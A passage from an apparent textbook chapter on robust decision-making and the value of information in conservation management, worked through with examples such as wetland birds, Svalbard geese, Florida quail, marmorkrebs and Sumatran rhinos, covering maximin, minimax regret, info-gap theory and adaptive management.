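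Carter and colleagues found that managers could limit spread down the rivers with little loss of protection, because the headwaters they would need to treat also hold much of the threatened wildlife. Limiting spread by wind meant giving up more protection. Some of the places from which seed can travel furthest are farmed valleys with little to protect, so money spent there does less for threatened species today. An agency responsible for the whole region therefore has more reason to treat seed sources than the managers of the High Plains do. Treating only the bogs is a robust strategy despite uncertainty about fire and seeds, as long as the aim is to protect the bogs and the budget stays near its present level.

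### Judging a strategy by its worst case

EVPI measures robustness as an average, but many people who ask for a robust strategy worry more about the worst case. Two common rules address the worst case without using the prior weights. Under maximin, the manager chooses the action whose worst score is highest. Under minimax regret, the manager chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Measure for the wetland | Restore water | Control predators | Preferred action |
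|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | 76 birds | 72 birds | Restore water |
| Worst score | 40 birds | 60 birds | Control predators |
| Worst regret | 50 birds | 40 birds | Control predators |

Either rule results in four fewer birds on average but a better worst case, which could be a worthwhile trade for a population in danger of dying out.

The two rules agree here, but they measure different things and can disagree. In the Skeena salmon example, a manager using maximin would not build a spawning channel, because without one the fishery is worth $240 million under either hypothesis, while either channel could leave it worth less. But if the permanent channel would have worked, building nothing forgoes $324 million. The worst regret is $105 million for the permanent channel and $64 million for the cheap temporary one, so the temporary channel is the best choice under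 minimax regret. Compromises of this kind tend to do well under that rule.

Maximin can lead to extremely cautious choices. Suppose controlling predators would leave 41 birds whatever the cause of the decline, while restoring the water would still leave 100 if water is the problem and 40 if predators are. A manager using maximin would control the predators, giving up 59 birds in the first case to gain one in the second. The manager would make the same choice even if 99 per cent sure that water was the problem.

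A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose the manager adds a third option, flooding the wetland much more deeply, which yields 112 birds if water is limiting and 20 if predators are. Its expected value, 75.2 birds, is slightly lower than that of restoring the water. Its worst result is the lowest of the three options and its worst regret is the highest, so it ranks first on none of the three measures. But it raises the best possible result if water is limiting to 112 birds, which increases the worst regret of controlling predators from 40 to 52. Restoring the water still has a worst regret of 50, so it becomes the minimax-regret choice. A manager who uses this rule should check whether the answer changes after removing the less serious options.

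When criteria disagree, a team may do better to look for an option that does well on all of them than to argue about which criterion is right. The nesting islands, for example, have the highest expected value, the highest worst score (85 birds) and a worst regret of only five birds.

Information can also be valuable to a manager who chooses a strategy by maximin. Without the islands, that manager controls predators and can count on at least 60 birds. A manager who knew the cause could count on at least 90, the lower of the two best results. Perfect information therefore raises the worst case by 30 birds, more than the 20 it adds on average. So the two meanings of "robust", maximin and low EVPI, can lead to opposite advice about whether to pay for a study.

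### Harvesting geese with nine rival models

The pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard winter in Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium. Like many European goose populations, they have increased greatly, and geese in such numbers damage farmland and overgraze the tundra in parts of the Arctic. Managers wanted to allow as much sustainable hunting as possible while keeping the population near 60,000 birds. *Uncertainty, robustness, and the value of information in managing an expanding Arctic goose population* (Johnson, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) compares strategies for doing so.

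They combined three models of survival with three models of reproduction to make the nine models. The models differ on whether survival and breeding fall as the population grows (density dependence) and on whether spring temperatures affect them. For each model, the team used stochastic dynamic programming, a method that finds the best action for every possible state of the population, taking account of chance and later years. This produced a rule that gives a harvest for each combination of young birds, adults and spring temperature. The team also calculated a rule for a manager who gives all nine models equal weight.

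Under every rule, the models predicted very different levels of success. Success was generally higher in the models without density dependence and lower in those where crowding reduces survival. The expected gain from knowing the right model was still only 3.0 per cent, because the equal-weights rule did nearly as well, on average, as the rules designed for each model. Someone who looked only at the spread of outcomes might have overestimated the value of more research.

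| Criterion | Harvest strategy it favours |
|---|---|
| Expected value with equal weights | The rule based on equal weights |
| Maximin | The rule for the model in which both survival and reproduction depend on goose numbers and spring temperature |
| Minimax regret | The rule based on equal weights |

Perfect information would bring an average gain of 6.2 per cent over the maximin strategy. The extra loss comes from the strategy, not from greater uncertainty about the geese. Similarly, perfect information on the wetland is worth 20 birds to a manager who would otherwise restore the water, but 24 to one who would otherwise control predators. If each percentage is relative to the strategy's own average, the maximin strategy gives up about 3 per cent of average performance for a better worst case. Johnson, Jensen and colleagues take this as a sign of how conservative maximin is, and suggest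 that risk-neutral managers would prefer the equal-weights rule.

An average loss of 3 per cent could still include a far larger loss under a single model. The equal-weights rule had the smallest maximum loss (the minimax-regret criterion) of the strategies the team compared, so none of the others offered better protection against choosing the wrong model. That maximum could still be large, and judging how bad it could be requires the figure itself.

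The 3.0 per cent is also an average over different states of the population. Williams and Johnson calculated the EVPI for different numbers of young and adult geese over a 50-year period. It was lowest for small populations, because a low harvest is then best under every model. It was highest when the combined numbers would bring the population close to the goal of 60,000, where they infer that the best harvest is most ambiguous. Successful management would keep the population near that goal, where the choice of model matters most.

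Biological uncertainty was large but made little difference, and Johnson, Jensen and colleagues suspect that much of the performance comes from adjusting the harvest to the number of birds and the weather. As a simplified example, suppose there are 60,000 geese, and before hunting the population grows by either 5 or 15 per cent a year. A manager who assumes 10 per cent growth and allows hunters to take 6,000 birds every year will have about 43,400 geese after five years if growth is slow, and about 80,200 if it is fast. A manager who counts the birds before each season and allows hunters to take the excess over 60,000 will keep the population at 60,000 either way. The harvest will be 3,000 or 9,000 birds a year, and the manager does not need to know the growth rate in advance.

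The second manager's strategy is robust because it uses new information every year, which is why Williams and Johnson warned against ending the counts. They add that managers who ignore changes in the population have more to gain from better information than the EVPI indicates, because the EVPI is calculated as if managers already make the best use of what they know.

Johnson, Jensen and colleagues concluded that a robust strategy, with no expectation of learning which model is right, could be nearly as effective as an adaptive one. They acknowledged that the low figure might also mean their set of nine models was too narrow. They defended the set by arguing that density dependence has to be central to any sustainable harvest, and that models in which survival and breeding vary at random already represent a worst case for managers. That defence is reasonable for ordinary variation in weather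 and food, but weaker for something outside all nine models, such as a new disease or a change in where the geese spend the winter. Managers did not give up on learning, and the geese now have an adaptive harvest programme. *Assessing the value of monitoring to biological inference and expected management performance* (Johnson, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) examines what the programme's monitoring contributes.

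### Quail in Florida

The goose team had population models and long experience of the species. *Uncertainty, robustness, and the value of information in managing a population of northern bobwhites* (Johnson, Hagan and colleagues, 2014) applies the same ideas with much less information. The northern bobwhite is a quail whose numbers have fallen throughout its range. It had declined severely on the Babcock-Webb Wildlife Management Area in southwestern Florida, where it is a featured species, and nobody could say with confidence why.

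At a workshop much like the one for the cranes, managers and scientists supplied the objectives, hypotheses, actions and predictions. The team then compared the actions using both expected value and robust criteria. Both supported improving water management, perhaps with some changes to hunting practices.

Judging by the EVPI, a robust strategy might do nearly as well as the best strategy with all the uncertainty resolved. The agreement between the criteria makes this more convincing. A manager of the wetland has to decide how much average performance to give up for safety. The manager of the Florida site largely avoids that tradeoff, because they can improve the water whether the concern is the average or the worst case.

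Johnson, Hagan and colleagues also calculated partial EVPIs and found that the most valuable questions to answer were whether hunters were taking too many birds and whether people were disturbing them. But if resolving every uncertainty would add little, answering the top-ranked question can add no more than that and may not justify a field study. The team thought the greatest benefit might come from a dynamic strategy, one that changes with the habitat and the bird population. This fits the goose example, where much of the gain seems to come from responding to current conditions.

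The workshop predictions are the main weakness of the case. If experts tend to give every action similar scores, out of caution or fatigue, the EVPI will be low even if the actions would really differ a great deal. As with the crane panel, it is worth going back to the experts, here about the predictions where a plausible change would make a different action the best.

### What a low average can hide

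Suppose the wetland manager becomes more confident that water is the problem and raises its weight from 0.6 to 0.95. Restoring the water then has an expected value of 97 birds, and the EVPI is 2.5 birds, or 2.6 per cent. That percentage is lower than the one for the geese, so by that standard restoring the water is a robust strategy. But if predators are the real problem, the manager will still end up with 40 birds instead of 90.

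| Weight on predators | Expected value of restoring water | EVPI | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 birds | 2.5 birds | 50 birds |
| 0.20 | 88 birds | 10 birds | 50 birds |
| 0.40 | 76 birds | 20 birds | 50 birds |

Restoring the water is the best choice in every row, so a manager can choose it confidently without knowing the exact weight on predators. The value of learning is much more sensitive to that weight. If it should have been 0.20 instead of 0.05, the EVPI is four times as high.

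In general, the EVPI limits how large a hidden loss can be. If r(h) is the regret of the currently preferred action under hypothesis h, the EVPI is the sum of p(h) × r(h) over all the hypotheses. No term in the sum can be larger than the total, so

r(h) ≤ EVPI / p(h).

With an EVPI of 2.5 birds, the regret under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 can be at most 5 birds. Under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05, it can be as much as 50, as it is on the wetland. A low EVPI thus protects well against large losses under likely hypotheses but very little under unlikely ones. In a real case, the crane study, the EVPI was 0.117, but restoring meadows fell short by 0.377 if human disturbance was causing the nest failures, a hypothesis to which the experts gave a weight of 0.1.

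If some action has a small worst regret, the EVPI must also be small, whatever the weights, because the EVPI is at most that action's average regret, which cannot exceed its worst regret. With the nesting islands on the list, learning is therefore worth at most five birds, even if managers disagree completely about how likely each cause is. For a team that cannot settle on weights, this is a stronger result than a low EVPI at one set of weights. *Robust climate policies under uncertainty* compares info-gap theory and robust decision making, which also look for strategies that perform well across many plausible futures.

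A percentage can also mislead, because it depends on what the analyst counts. The original EVPI of 20 birds is 26 per cent of the 76 expected on the wetland. If the agency also counts 1,000 birds on other wetlands that neither action would affect, the EVPI falls to less than 2 per cent of the total, even though the decision is the same. A percentage means even less for a combined score that runs from 0 to 1, because the zero is only the worst value in the table. It is better to report the EVPI in the original units first.

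A strategy with a low EVPI may still be a poor one. Suppose the wetland manager's budget is halved, so that restoring the water yields 45 birds if water is the problem and 36 if predators are, while controlling predators yields 40 and 35 respectively. Restoring the water is better in both cases, so the EVPI is zero. But if the aim was to have at least 60 birds, the strategy fails under both hypotheses, and the manager needs more money or a better idea. The willow result is somewhat similar, since treating only the bogs was best partly because the budget ruled out anything more ambitious. On the original wetland figures, by contrast, controlling predators meets the 60-bird target whatever the cause, so it is robust by that criterion even though the EVPI is 20 birds.

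The weights on the objectives should be examined as carefully as the weights on the hypotheses. *The value of information is context dependent* (Healy, Runge and colleagues, 2024) analysed how to manage river temperatures for several species of fish. The value of reducing uncertainty was highest when the decision-makers slightly favoured the green sturgeon. The options may have been closest to equally good under that weighting. A low EVPI under one set of priorities is therefore weak evidence that a strategy will suit an agency, or a later manager, with different priorities.

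An analyst can leave out the worst regret when every hypothesis has a substantial weight and the EVPI is very small, because the inequality above then rules out a large loss. In most other cases the analyst should report both the EVPI and the worst regret, especially when the decision is hard to reverse, when the weights come from a few experts, or when the manager would find a bad outcome much worse than its effect on the average suggests. The worst regret should come with the hypothesis that produces it and the weight on that hypothesis. For the confident wetland manager, the analyst would report that restoring the water falls short of the best possible result by 2.5 birds on average, with a 1 in 20 chance that it falls short by 50 because predators are taking the eggs and chicks. The manager might still restore the water without waiting for a study, but would know to look for raided nests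 in the first spring and to set aside some money for traps.

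## When no single set of probabilities can be defended

Experts may be unable to give, or agree on, the prior weights that a value-of-information calculation needs. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) point out in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* that a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior when data are sparse. An arbitrary prior can then determine both which action looks best and how much a study seems to be worth.

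Suppose the wetland team can agree only that the weight on water lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Weight on water | Restore water | Control predators | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64 birds | 78 birds | 16 birds |
| 0.5 | 70 birds | 75 birds | 20 birds |
| 0.556 | 73.3 birds | 73.3 birds | 22.2 birds |
| 0.6 | 76 birds | 72 birds | 20 birds |
| 0.7 | 82 birds | 69 birds | 15 birds |
| 0.8 | 88 birds | 66 birds | 10 birds |

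The best action switches at a weight of about 0.56, well inside the range, so the team cannot say which action has the higher expected value. It can still bound the EVPI, which runs from 10 to about 22 birds. At $1,000 a bird, perfect information is worth between $10,000 and about $22,200, whichever of these weights is right.

The simplest response to the objection is to report results over the whole range like this. The value of learning is calculated in the usual way at each weight. The survey that is right 80 per cent of the time has an EVSI of 6.8 birds at a weight of 0.4, 13.3 birds at the switching point and 1.6 birds at 0.8. If it costs $1,500, everyone on the team should want it, even though they disagree about the cause of the decline. If it costs $5,000, it is worth buying only at weights below about 0.73, so the team only has to settle whether the weight is above or below that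 figure.

For an agency that would otherwise restore the water regardless, perfect information is worth more at the low end of the range (30 birds instead of 16 at a weight of 0.4).

Averaging the weights 0.4 and 0.8 to get 0.6 would hide the disagreement, as averaging experts' weights can. Giving each weight a probability of one half would also hide it, because the expected values would be the same as for a weight of 0.6.

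### Putting bounds on the probabilities

In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst keeps every prior that the experts consider reasonable, updates each one by Bayes' theorem when data arrive, and discards actions that do badly under all of them. Over the team's range, restoring the water has an expected value of 64 to 88 birds, and controlling predators has an expected value of 66 to 78. These intervals overlap, so neither action can be discarded in favor of the other. The nesting islands would have an expected value of 89 to 93 birds, which is higher than either alternative across the whole range, so the team could choose them without settling the weight.

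Learning can also lead the team to agree on what to do, even if they still disagree about the probability. If the 80 per cent survey points to water, the range of weights moves from 0.4–0.8 to 0.73–0.94, which is entirely above the switching point. If it points to predators, the range moves to 0.14–0.50, which is entirely below it.

Sahlin and colleagues apply the method to marmorkrebs, a crayfish that reproduces by cloning and can bring disease to Sweden's threatened native crayfish. Marmorkrebs turned up in Sweden in November 2012. Managers removed 12 animals, a very cold winter followed, and by spring nobody knew whether any were left. Trial fishing that summer caught none.

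The team let the prior probability that crayfish remained range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the chance that the fishing would detect them from 0.1 to 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the lowest probability after the empty catch is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.05, and the highest is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.89. So the managers learned very little from the fishing. A survey with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the animals would have lowered the upper limit to 0.47.

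The managers had six options. They could only inform the public, fish the animals out, or drain the water and then use one of four treatments: removing the animals by hand, dredging and sieving, applying a biocide, or raising the pH. The team also used ranges for the chance that each option would work and for an expert's weights on ecological harm, its duration, feasibility and cost. The team ruled out the biocide and the higher pH at once, although the experts considered the biocide certain to work. It ruled out dredging after comparing the options at the same prior and detection rate. This is a fairer test than checking whether the intervals overlap, which can compare one option's result at a prior of 0.1 with another's at 0.9, even though the two priors cannot both be right.

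Three options remained, and fishing had the best worst case. But the managers had done nothing, and by 2021 nobody had found another marmorkrebs. The analysis was useful for excluding drastic measures, but it is biased towards cheap ones because a failed eradication lowers only the scores for ecological harm and duration. Doing nothing therefore keeps its full scores for cost and feasibility even if the crayfish spread.

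### Measuring how wrong an estimate can be

Experts who cannot give a probability may be unable to give bounds either. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim introduced in 2001, does without them. The analyst starts from a best estimate, sets the lowest acceptable result, and finds how far the estimate could be wrong before an action might miss it:

robustness of a = the largest α for which the lowest expected value of a, over all values within α of the estimate, still meets the requirement.

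Suppose the wetland team's best estimate of the weight on water is 0.6 and it needs an expected 70 birds. Restoring the water meets this requirement if the weight is at least 0.50, so the estimate can be too high by up to 0.10. Controlling predators meets it if the weight is at most 0.67, so the estimate can be too low by up to 0.07. Restoring the water is more robust because it tolerates a larger error. If the team needs only 65 birds, the tolerable error rises to 0.18 for restoring the water and 0.23 for controlling predators, so controlling predators becomes the more robust choice.

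Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, apply the theory to the Sumatran rhino, using illustrative numbers based loosely on a 1987 analysis. They consider four threats to a population, which are poaching (probability 0.1), habitat loss (0.3), disease (0.1) and demographic accidents (0.5), or chance runs of deaths or failed births. They score each action by the probability that the population persists for 30 years. Captive breeding has the highest expected score, 0.195, compared with 0.14 for a new reserve and 0.095 for moving animals elsewhere.

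But much of captive breeding's score comes from the unlikely case that poaching is the threat, in which it gives a 0.9 chance of persistence. If demographic accidents are the threat, the chance is only 0.01. Suppose every figure could be wrong by 20 per cent. In the worst case, the probability of demographic accidents rises to 0.6, and all the other probabilities and all the scores fall by a fifth. Captive breeding's expected score is then 0.126. The table gives the largest error that each option can tolerate.

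| Lowest acceptable expected score | Captive breeding | New reserve | Moving animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 11% | Cannot meet it |
| 0.07 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 55% | 36% |

These percentages follow from the probabilities and scores that Regan and colleagues published. In their graph, the reserve overtakes captive breeding at an error of about 15 per cent, but calculating the crossover from those numbers gives about 41 per cent. The case for the reserve is therefore weaker than they suggest, and it depends on being willing to accept a very low chance of persistence.

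Captive breeding failed to increase rhino numbers, and the captures substantially harmed at least some wild populations. That does not show that info-gap theory would have led to a better choice. As Regan and colleagues acknowledge, the 1987 analysis may have left out relevant threats, or its figures may have been right and the outcome unlucky.

Info-gap theory does not assign probabilities to a study's possible results, so it cannot be used to calculate an EVSI, but it can show how precise the estimates need to be. For example, a manager who requires a score of 0.12 can rely on captive breeding if research establishes that every figure is within 22 per cent of its estimate.

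### The dispute over info-gap theory

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been info-gap theory's most persistent critic. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proves that the info-gap model is a special case of maximin, contrary to Ben-Haim's claim that it is radically different from existing theories. In the proof, the decision-maker chooses an action and an error size α, and an opponent, "Nature", then picks the worst values within α of the estimate. The decision-maker scores α if the action still meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. Maximising the worst score gives exactly the info-gap answer.

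Sniedovich's other objection matters more to a manager. Info-gap theory tests an action only around the best estimate, which is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. If the wetland team starts from 0.5 instead of 0.6 and still needs 70 birds, restoring the water can tolerate no error while controlling predators can tolerate 0.17, so the recommendation reverses. A team that cannot defend 0.6 has no obvious reason to measure errors from it. Sniedovich also proves that the answer stays the same however far outside the tested region the true value might lie.

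In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich makes the same complaint about a study of the mountain plover, an endangered bird. He equates info-gap robustness with the "radius of stability", a much older measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. He considers such local measures unsuitable for extreme uncertainty.

Defenders reply that info-gap theory, unlike maximin, does not require anyone to know the worst case. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* adds that it is often impractical to describe a worst case when even typical cases are poorly understood, whereas policymakers can usually say which outcomes are acceptable. This difference matters in practice because it changes what the analyst has to supply, but it doesn't refute the proof or solve the problem of the starting estimate.

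In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues more broadly that under severe uncertainty even a probabilistic model may be badly wrong, so aiming for an adequate result is usually more reliable than aiming for the best predicted one. He adds that robust choices are often more likely to succeed, and cites evidence of such strategies in animal foraging and financial markets, where competition eliminates those who choose badly. But whether the more robust choice is more likely to succeed depends on which errors are likely. With a requirement of 65 birds, controlling predators fails if the weight on water should be above 0.83, and restoring the water fails if it should be below 0.42. Controlling predators tolerates the larger error, but it is less likely to succeed if the team is more likely to have underestimated the weight than to have overestimated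 it.

Info-gap theory seems most useful when managers have a reasonable estimate but don't know how much error their plan can tolerate. Post van der Burg, Bly and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Budget Sufficiency, Cost Efficiency, and Uncertainty*, use it this way for burrowing owls on 297 prairie dog colonies in Nebraska. They had three years of owl counts and tested errors of up to one standard error in every colony's prediction. With enough money to manage all the colonies, moving prairie dogs into them was both the best plan according to the estimates and the most robust. With less money, the choice depended slightly on how much error the managers wanted to guard against. Because one standard error is an ordinary amount of statistical uncertainty, Sniedovich's objection largely doesn't apply to this study, but we also learn little from it about severe uncertainty.

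### Testing strategies across many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) does not rely on one starting estimate. In *Demonstrating the Applicability of a Robust Decision Making (RDM) to Conservation Decision-Making*, Tingstad, Lempert and colleagues describe it as a method for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to results or how probable the important inputs are. The analyst runs each strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then looks for the conditions under which it does badly.

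Analysts can leave probabilities until the end of the analysis. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes an analysis for the Port of Los Angeles that first identified the conditions in which an investment would pay for itself, then estimated how probable those conditions would have to be to justify the investment. For the wetland, the equivalent threshold is a 0.44 probability that predators are the problem, so the team only has to judge whether the evidence puts the probability above or below that.

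Tingstad and colleagues tried RDM on the northern pygmy salamander, which lives high in the southern Appalachians. On average, their models predict that only 8 per cent of its present range will still be suitable by mid-century. They compared two simplified strategies for adding a parcel 800 metres square to a national park. A static strategy buys the parcel with the best average forecast now. An adaptive strategy leases the best two, waits to see which climate projection is proving right, and then buys the better one. The risk is that the habitat deteriorates during the wait.

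Combining 11 climate projections with different habitat models produced 1,430 futures. The habitat chosen under the adaptive strategy tended to be slightly better across a wide range of them. The comparison left out the prices of leases and land, which could easily outweigh this small advantage.

In RDM, analysts account for learning by comparing a strategy that is adjusted as new information arrives with one that is not. Here the adaptive strategy is adjusted only in response to information about the climate, but the choice of climate projection accounted for 6 per cent of the variance in habitat scores, compared with 51 per cent for the choice of environmental variables in the habitat models and 37 per cent for the type of model. Research on what limits the salamander might therefore help more than waiting to see how the climate changes, provided that the findings could change which parcel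 to buy.

An analyst using RDM can count the futures in which learning helps without assigning probabilities to them. The count depends on how many variants of each model the analyst happened to include, so 1,000 futures out of 1,430 does not mean that learning has a 70 per cent chance of helping.

### How free information can look harmful

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected value, applies to someone with a single set of probabilities but can fail for someone with a range of them. Suppose a bet on a coin that everyone agrees is fair costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads. Its expected value is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so even a very cautious person should accept.

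Now suppose somebody tosses the coin out of sight and offers a free signal before the bet. The signal is "match" if the coin is heads and some unrelated event A is true, or if the coin is tails and A is false. Otherwise it is "no match". Nobody has any idea how probable A is. If its probability is a, then a match has a probability of 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5, and

probability of heads after a match = 0.5a / 0.5 = a
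probability of heads after no match = 1 − a.

Because *a* can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads after either signal can be too. This spreading of a precise probability into a range is called dilation. The bet is now worth anything from −0.4 to 0.6.

A cautious person might follow gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose lowest expected value is highest. After either signal, that person will refuse the bet, because refusing is worth 0 and the lowest expected value of accepting is −0.4. Without the signal, they would accept the bet, which they value at 0.1. If they foresee this, they would pay any amount below 0.1 to avoid receiving the signal.

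The harm comes from combining a range of values for a with the cautious rule. For any single value of a, the signal does no harm. If a is 0.9, for example, the bet is worth 0.5 after a match and −0.3 after no match. Betting only after a match gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 without the signal.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence in such problems. Bradley and Steele (2016) build on their work in *Can free evidence be bad?* and compare a person with a range of probabilities to a committee. If one member is sure A is true and another is sure it is false, either of them, deciding alone, would want the signal, because it would tell them how the coin had landed and raise their expected gain from 0.1 to 0.3. But they would interpret the signal in opposite ways, and the committee,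 following its cautious rule, would then refuse the bet. Knowing this, both members prefer to go without the signal.

This could happen to real advisers. If surveyors find many fox tracks on the wetland, one adviser may conclude that foxes are eating the chicks, and another that foxes are keeping down the rats that eat the eggs. Even if the advisers agreed on a decision before the survey, they could then be deadlocked because nobody knows how to interpret the tracks.

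Bradley and Steele set out three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise probabilities can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes permits such payment. They keep the last two and weaken the first to the claim that a rational person must never be *required* to avoid free evidence.

Gamma-maximin fails this weaker test. A more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range, passes it. After the signal, this rule permits both taking and refusing the bet. Bradley and Steele prove that it also always permits learning. By Good's theorem, under each probability in the range, making the best choices after learning has at least as high an expected value as deciding now. The rule still permits those choices once the evidence arrives,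 so it cannot exclude learning in favour of deciding now. The proof shows that the rule never requires a manager to pay to avoid information, but it gives little help in deciding whether to buy a survey, because the rule may permit both buying and not buying.

Later replies look for a stronger sense in which evidence is valuable. Using a version of the coin problem, Molinari (2023) proposes in *Trust the Evidence* that people value evidence if they treat their better-informed selves as experts. He proves that people with imprecise probabilities do so, under suitable definitions of trust, even when a decision rule would let them pay to avoid the evidence. This defends imprecise probabilities against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't measure how much a study is worth.

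Ye gives a more practical answer in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, arguing that more evidence is always at least as good as less for people who are certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. Evidence adds plans, such as betting only after a match, and takes none away. In the coin problem, the cautious person can plan to bet whatever the signal is, which is worth 0.1 for every value of a, so the signal does not leave them worse off. The plan is hard to keep to, however, because once the signal arrives, refusing the bet is best under the same cautious rule.

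### Agreeing on a plan before the survey

An agency may find it easier than an individual to keep to a plan, because it can put its response to each result in writing before the fieldwork begins. An analyst who wants both robustness and a value of information can then evaluate whole plans over the range of weights. The table shows this evaluation for the 80 per cent survey of the wetland, before the survey's cost is subtracted.

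| Plan | Weight on water 0.4 | Weight 0.556 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore water without a survey | 64 birds | 73.3 birds | 88 birds |
| Control predators without a survey | 78 birds | 73.3 birds | 66 birds |
| Survey, then treat the cause it indicates | 84.8 birds | 86.7 birds | 89.6 birds |

The survey plan is best at every weight in the range. It also appeals to a cautious manager, because it raises the lowest expected value from 66 birds to 84.8. Nobody should want to abandon the plan halfway, since either survey result moves the whole range to one side of the switching point. With a survey of only 60 per cent accuracy, the range would still include the switching point after either result. The weight on water would lie between 0.50 and 0.86 after a result favouring water, and between 0.31 and 0.73 after a result favouring predators, so the team would need to commit to the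 plan in advance or expect the argument to resume.

If the 80 per cent survey costs $5,000, the equivalent of five birds, the survey plan is no longer best at every weight, because at 0.8 it yields 3.4 fewer birds than restoring the water immediately. But restoring the water immediately yields 15.8 fewer birds than the survey plan at a weight of 0.4, and controlling predators immediately yields 18.6 fewer at 0.8. A team that wants to limit its largest expected loss across the range would therefore buy the survey, even though its most confident member would prefer to restore the water immediately.

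## Learning while managing

A manager who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly can learn without commissioning a separate study. If the agency restores the wetland's water and counts the birds five years later, the count is evidence about what caused the decline and can inform the next decision. Adaptive management makes deliberate use of such evidence. The analysis becomes harder because an action affects both the wetland and what the manager will know about it.

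### The weights as part of the state

In a repeated decision, the best action depends on the current state of the system, x, which might be the number of birds and the depth of the water. It also depends on the current weights on the hypotheses, so the manager has to keep track of both. Let q be the list of weights, with q(h) the weight on hypothesis h. At the start these are the prior weights. If the manager takes action a in state x and then observes a new state x′, Bayes' theorem gives the new weight on h:

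q′(h) = q(h) × P_h(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a, q).

Here P_h(x′ | x, a) is the probability of reaching x′ if h is true, and P(x′ | x, a, q) is the average of those probabilities over the hypotheses, using the current weights.

Williams and Johnson (2018), in *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems*, write the best total that a manager can expect from state x with weights q as

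V(x, q) = max_a {R(a, x) + λ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, q) V(x′, q′)}.

R(a, x) is this year's return, such as a harvest or a number of birds minus the cost of the action. The sum is the average value of the situations the manager might be in next year, each with its own state and updated weights. The discount factor λ is 1 if later returns count as much as present ones, and lower if they count for less. The manager picks the action that maximizes this year's return plus the discounted future value.

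V appears on both sides of the equation, so for a programme with a fixed end the computer starts with the last year, when only the immediate return matters. It uses those values to calculate the values for the year before, and so on back to the present. The goose team used this method, called stochastic dynamic programming, which produces an action for every combination of state and weights.

The weights make the calculation much larger. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible sets of weights for two hypotheses and 43,758 for nine. The computer has to find the best action for each set in every state of the population.

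### Passive and active adaptive management

The equation above defines active adaptive management. Because the updated weights q′ appear on the right, the manager takes account of what each action would reveal. In passive adaptive management, the manager chooses as if the weights would never change:

V(x, q) = max_a {R(a, x) + λ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, q) V(x′, q)}.

A passive manager still updates the weights after every count and recalculates the best action, but never chooses an action to learn from it.

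Suppose the wetland manager chooses a remedy twice, each time for five years, and the first choice has no lasting effect on the wetland. Rain also affects bird numbers, so the count after restoring the water would point to the true cause only 60 per cent of the time. If staff trapped predators instead, they could compare nests inside and outside the trapped area, and that comparison would point to the true cause 80 per cent of the time. The second-period figures below use the values already calculated for surveys that are 60 and 80 per cent accurate.

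| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore water twice, whatever the count | 76 birds | 76 birds | 152 birds |
| Restore water, then use the result | 76 birds | 78.4 birds | 154.4 birds |
| Control predators, then use the result | 72 birds | 87.2 birds | 159.2 birds |

A passive manager restores the water first because, with fixed weights, that appears to yield four more birds. An active manager controls the predators first, giving up four birds now for an expected 8.8 more in the second period. If both actions were equally informative, the two managers would make the same first choice. A probing action is one taken partly for what it reveals. For Walters's salmon, an example would be letting many more fish than usual spawn, which would reduce that year's catch.

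In their 2015 paper on the pink-footed geese, Williams and Johnson say that the active solution is often hard to find and that the passive one is usually a good approximation. They define the EVPI for a repeated decision as

EVPI(x, q) = Σ_h q(h) V_h(x) − V(x, q),

where V_h(x) is the best total for a manager who knows that h is true. On the wetland, a fully informed manager can expect 96 birds in each period, or 192 altogether, so the EVPI is 192 − 159.2 = 32.8 birds. For a manager who would never use the results of the first action, perfect information is worth 40. The lower figure is what the manager would gain from knowing the cause today instead of partly discovering it along the way. An analyst who uses the passive value for the second term will slightly overstate the EVPI, and this applies to the 3 per cent reported for the geese.

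Williams and Johnson also calculated the value of finding out whether each of the nine goose models was the right one. These values were similar, so there was no obvious model to test first.

### Deciding whether to start a programme

An adaptive programme can improve a series of decisions only if the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is positive. The analysis of the Australian willows stopped at this test because the EVPI was so low. The EVPI should be calculated for the whole series, since it may be near zero in today's state and much higher in a state the system is likely to reach.

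Learning while managing is worthwhile only if the EVPI is positive and the manager can reduce the uncertainty soon enough to use the answer and at an acceptable cost. Suppose the wetland manager will choose a remedy four times, at five-year intervals, and is considering controlling predators in the first period to learn the cause. For simplicity, the manager learns only from that period. The table starts with the EVPI for a manager who would otherwise restore the water every time, then makes deductions one at a time.

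| Condition added | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The manager knows the cause from the start | 80 birds |
| The answer arrives after the first period | 60 birds |
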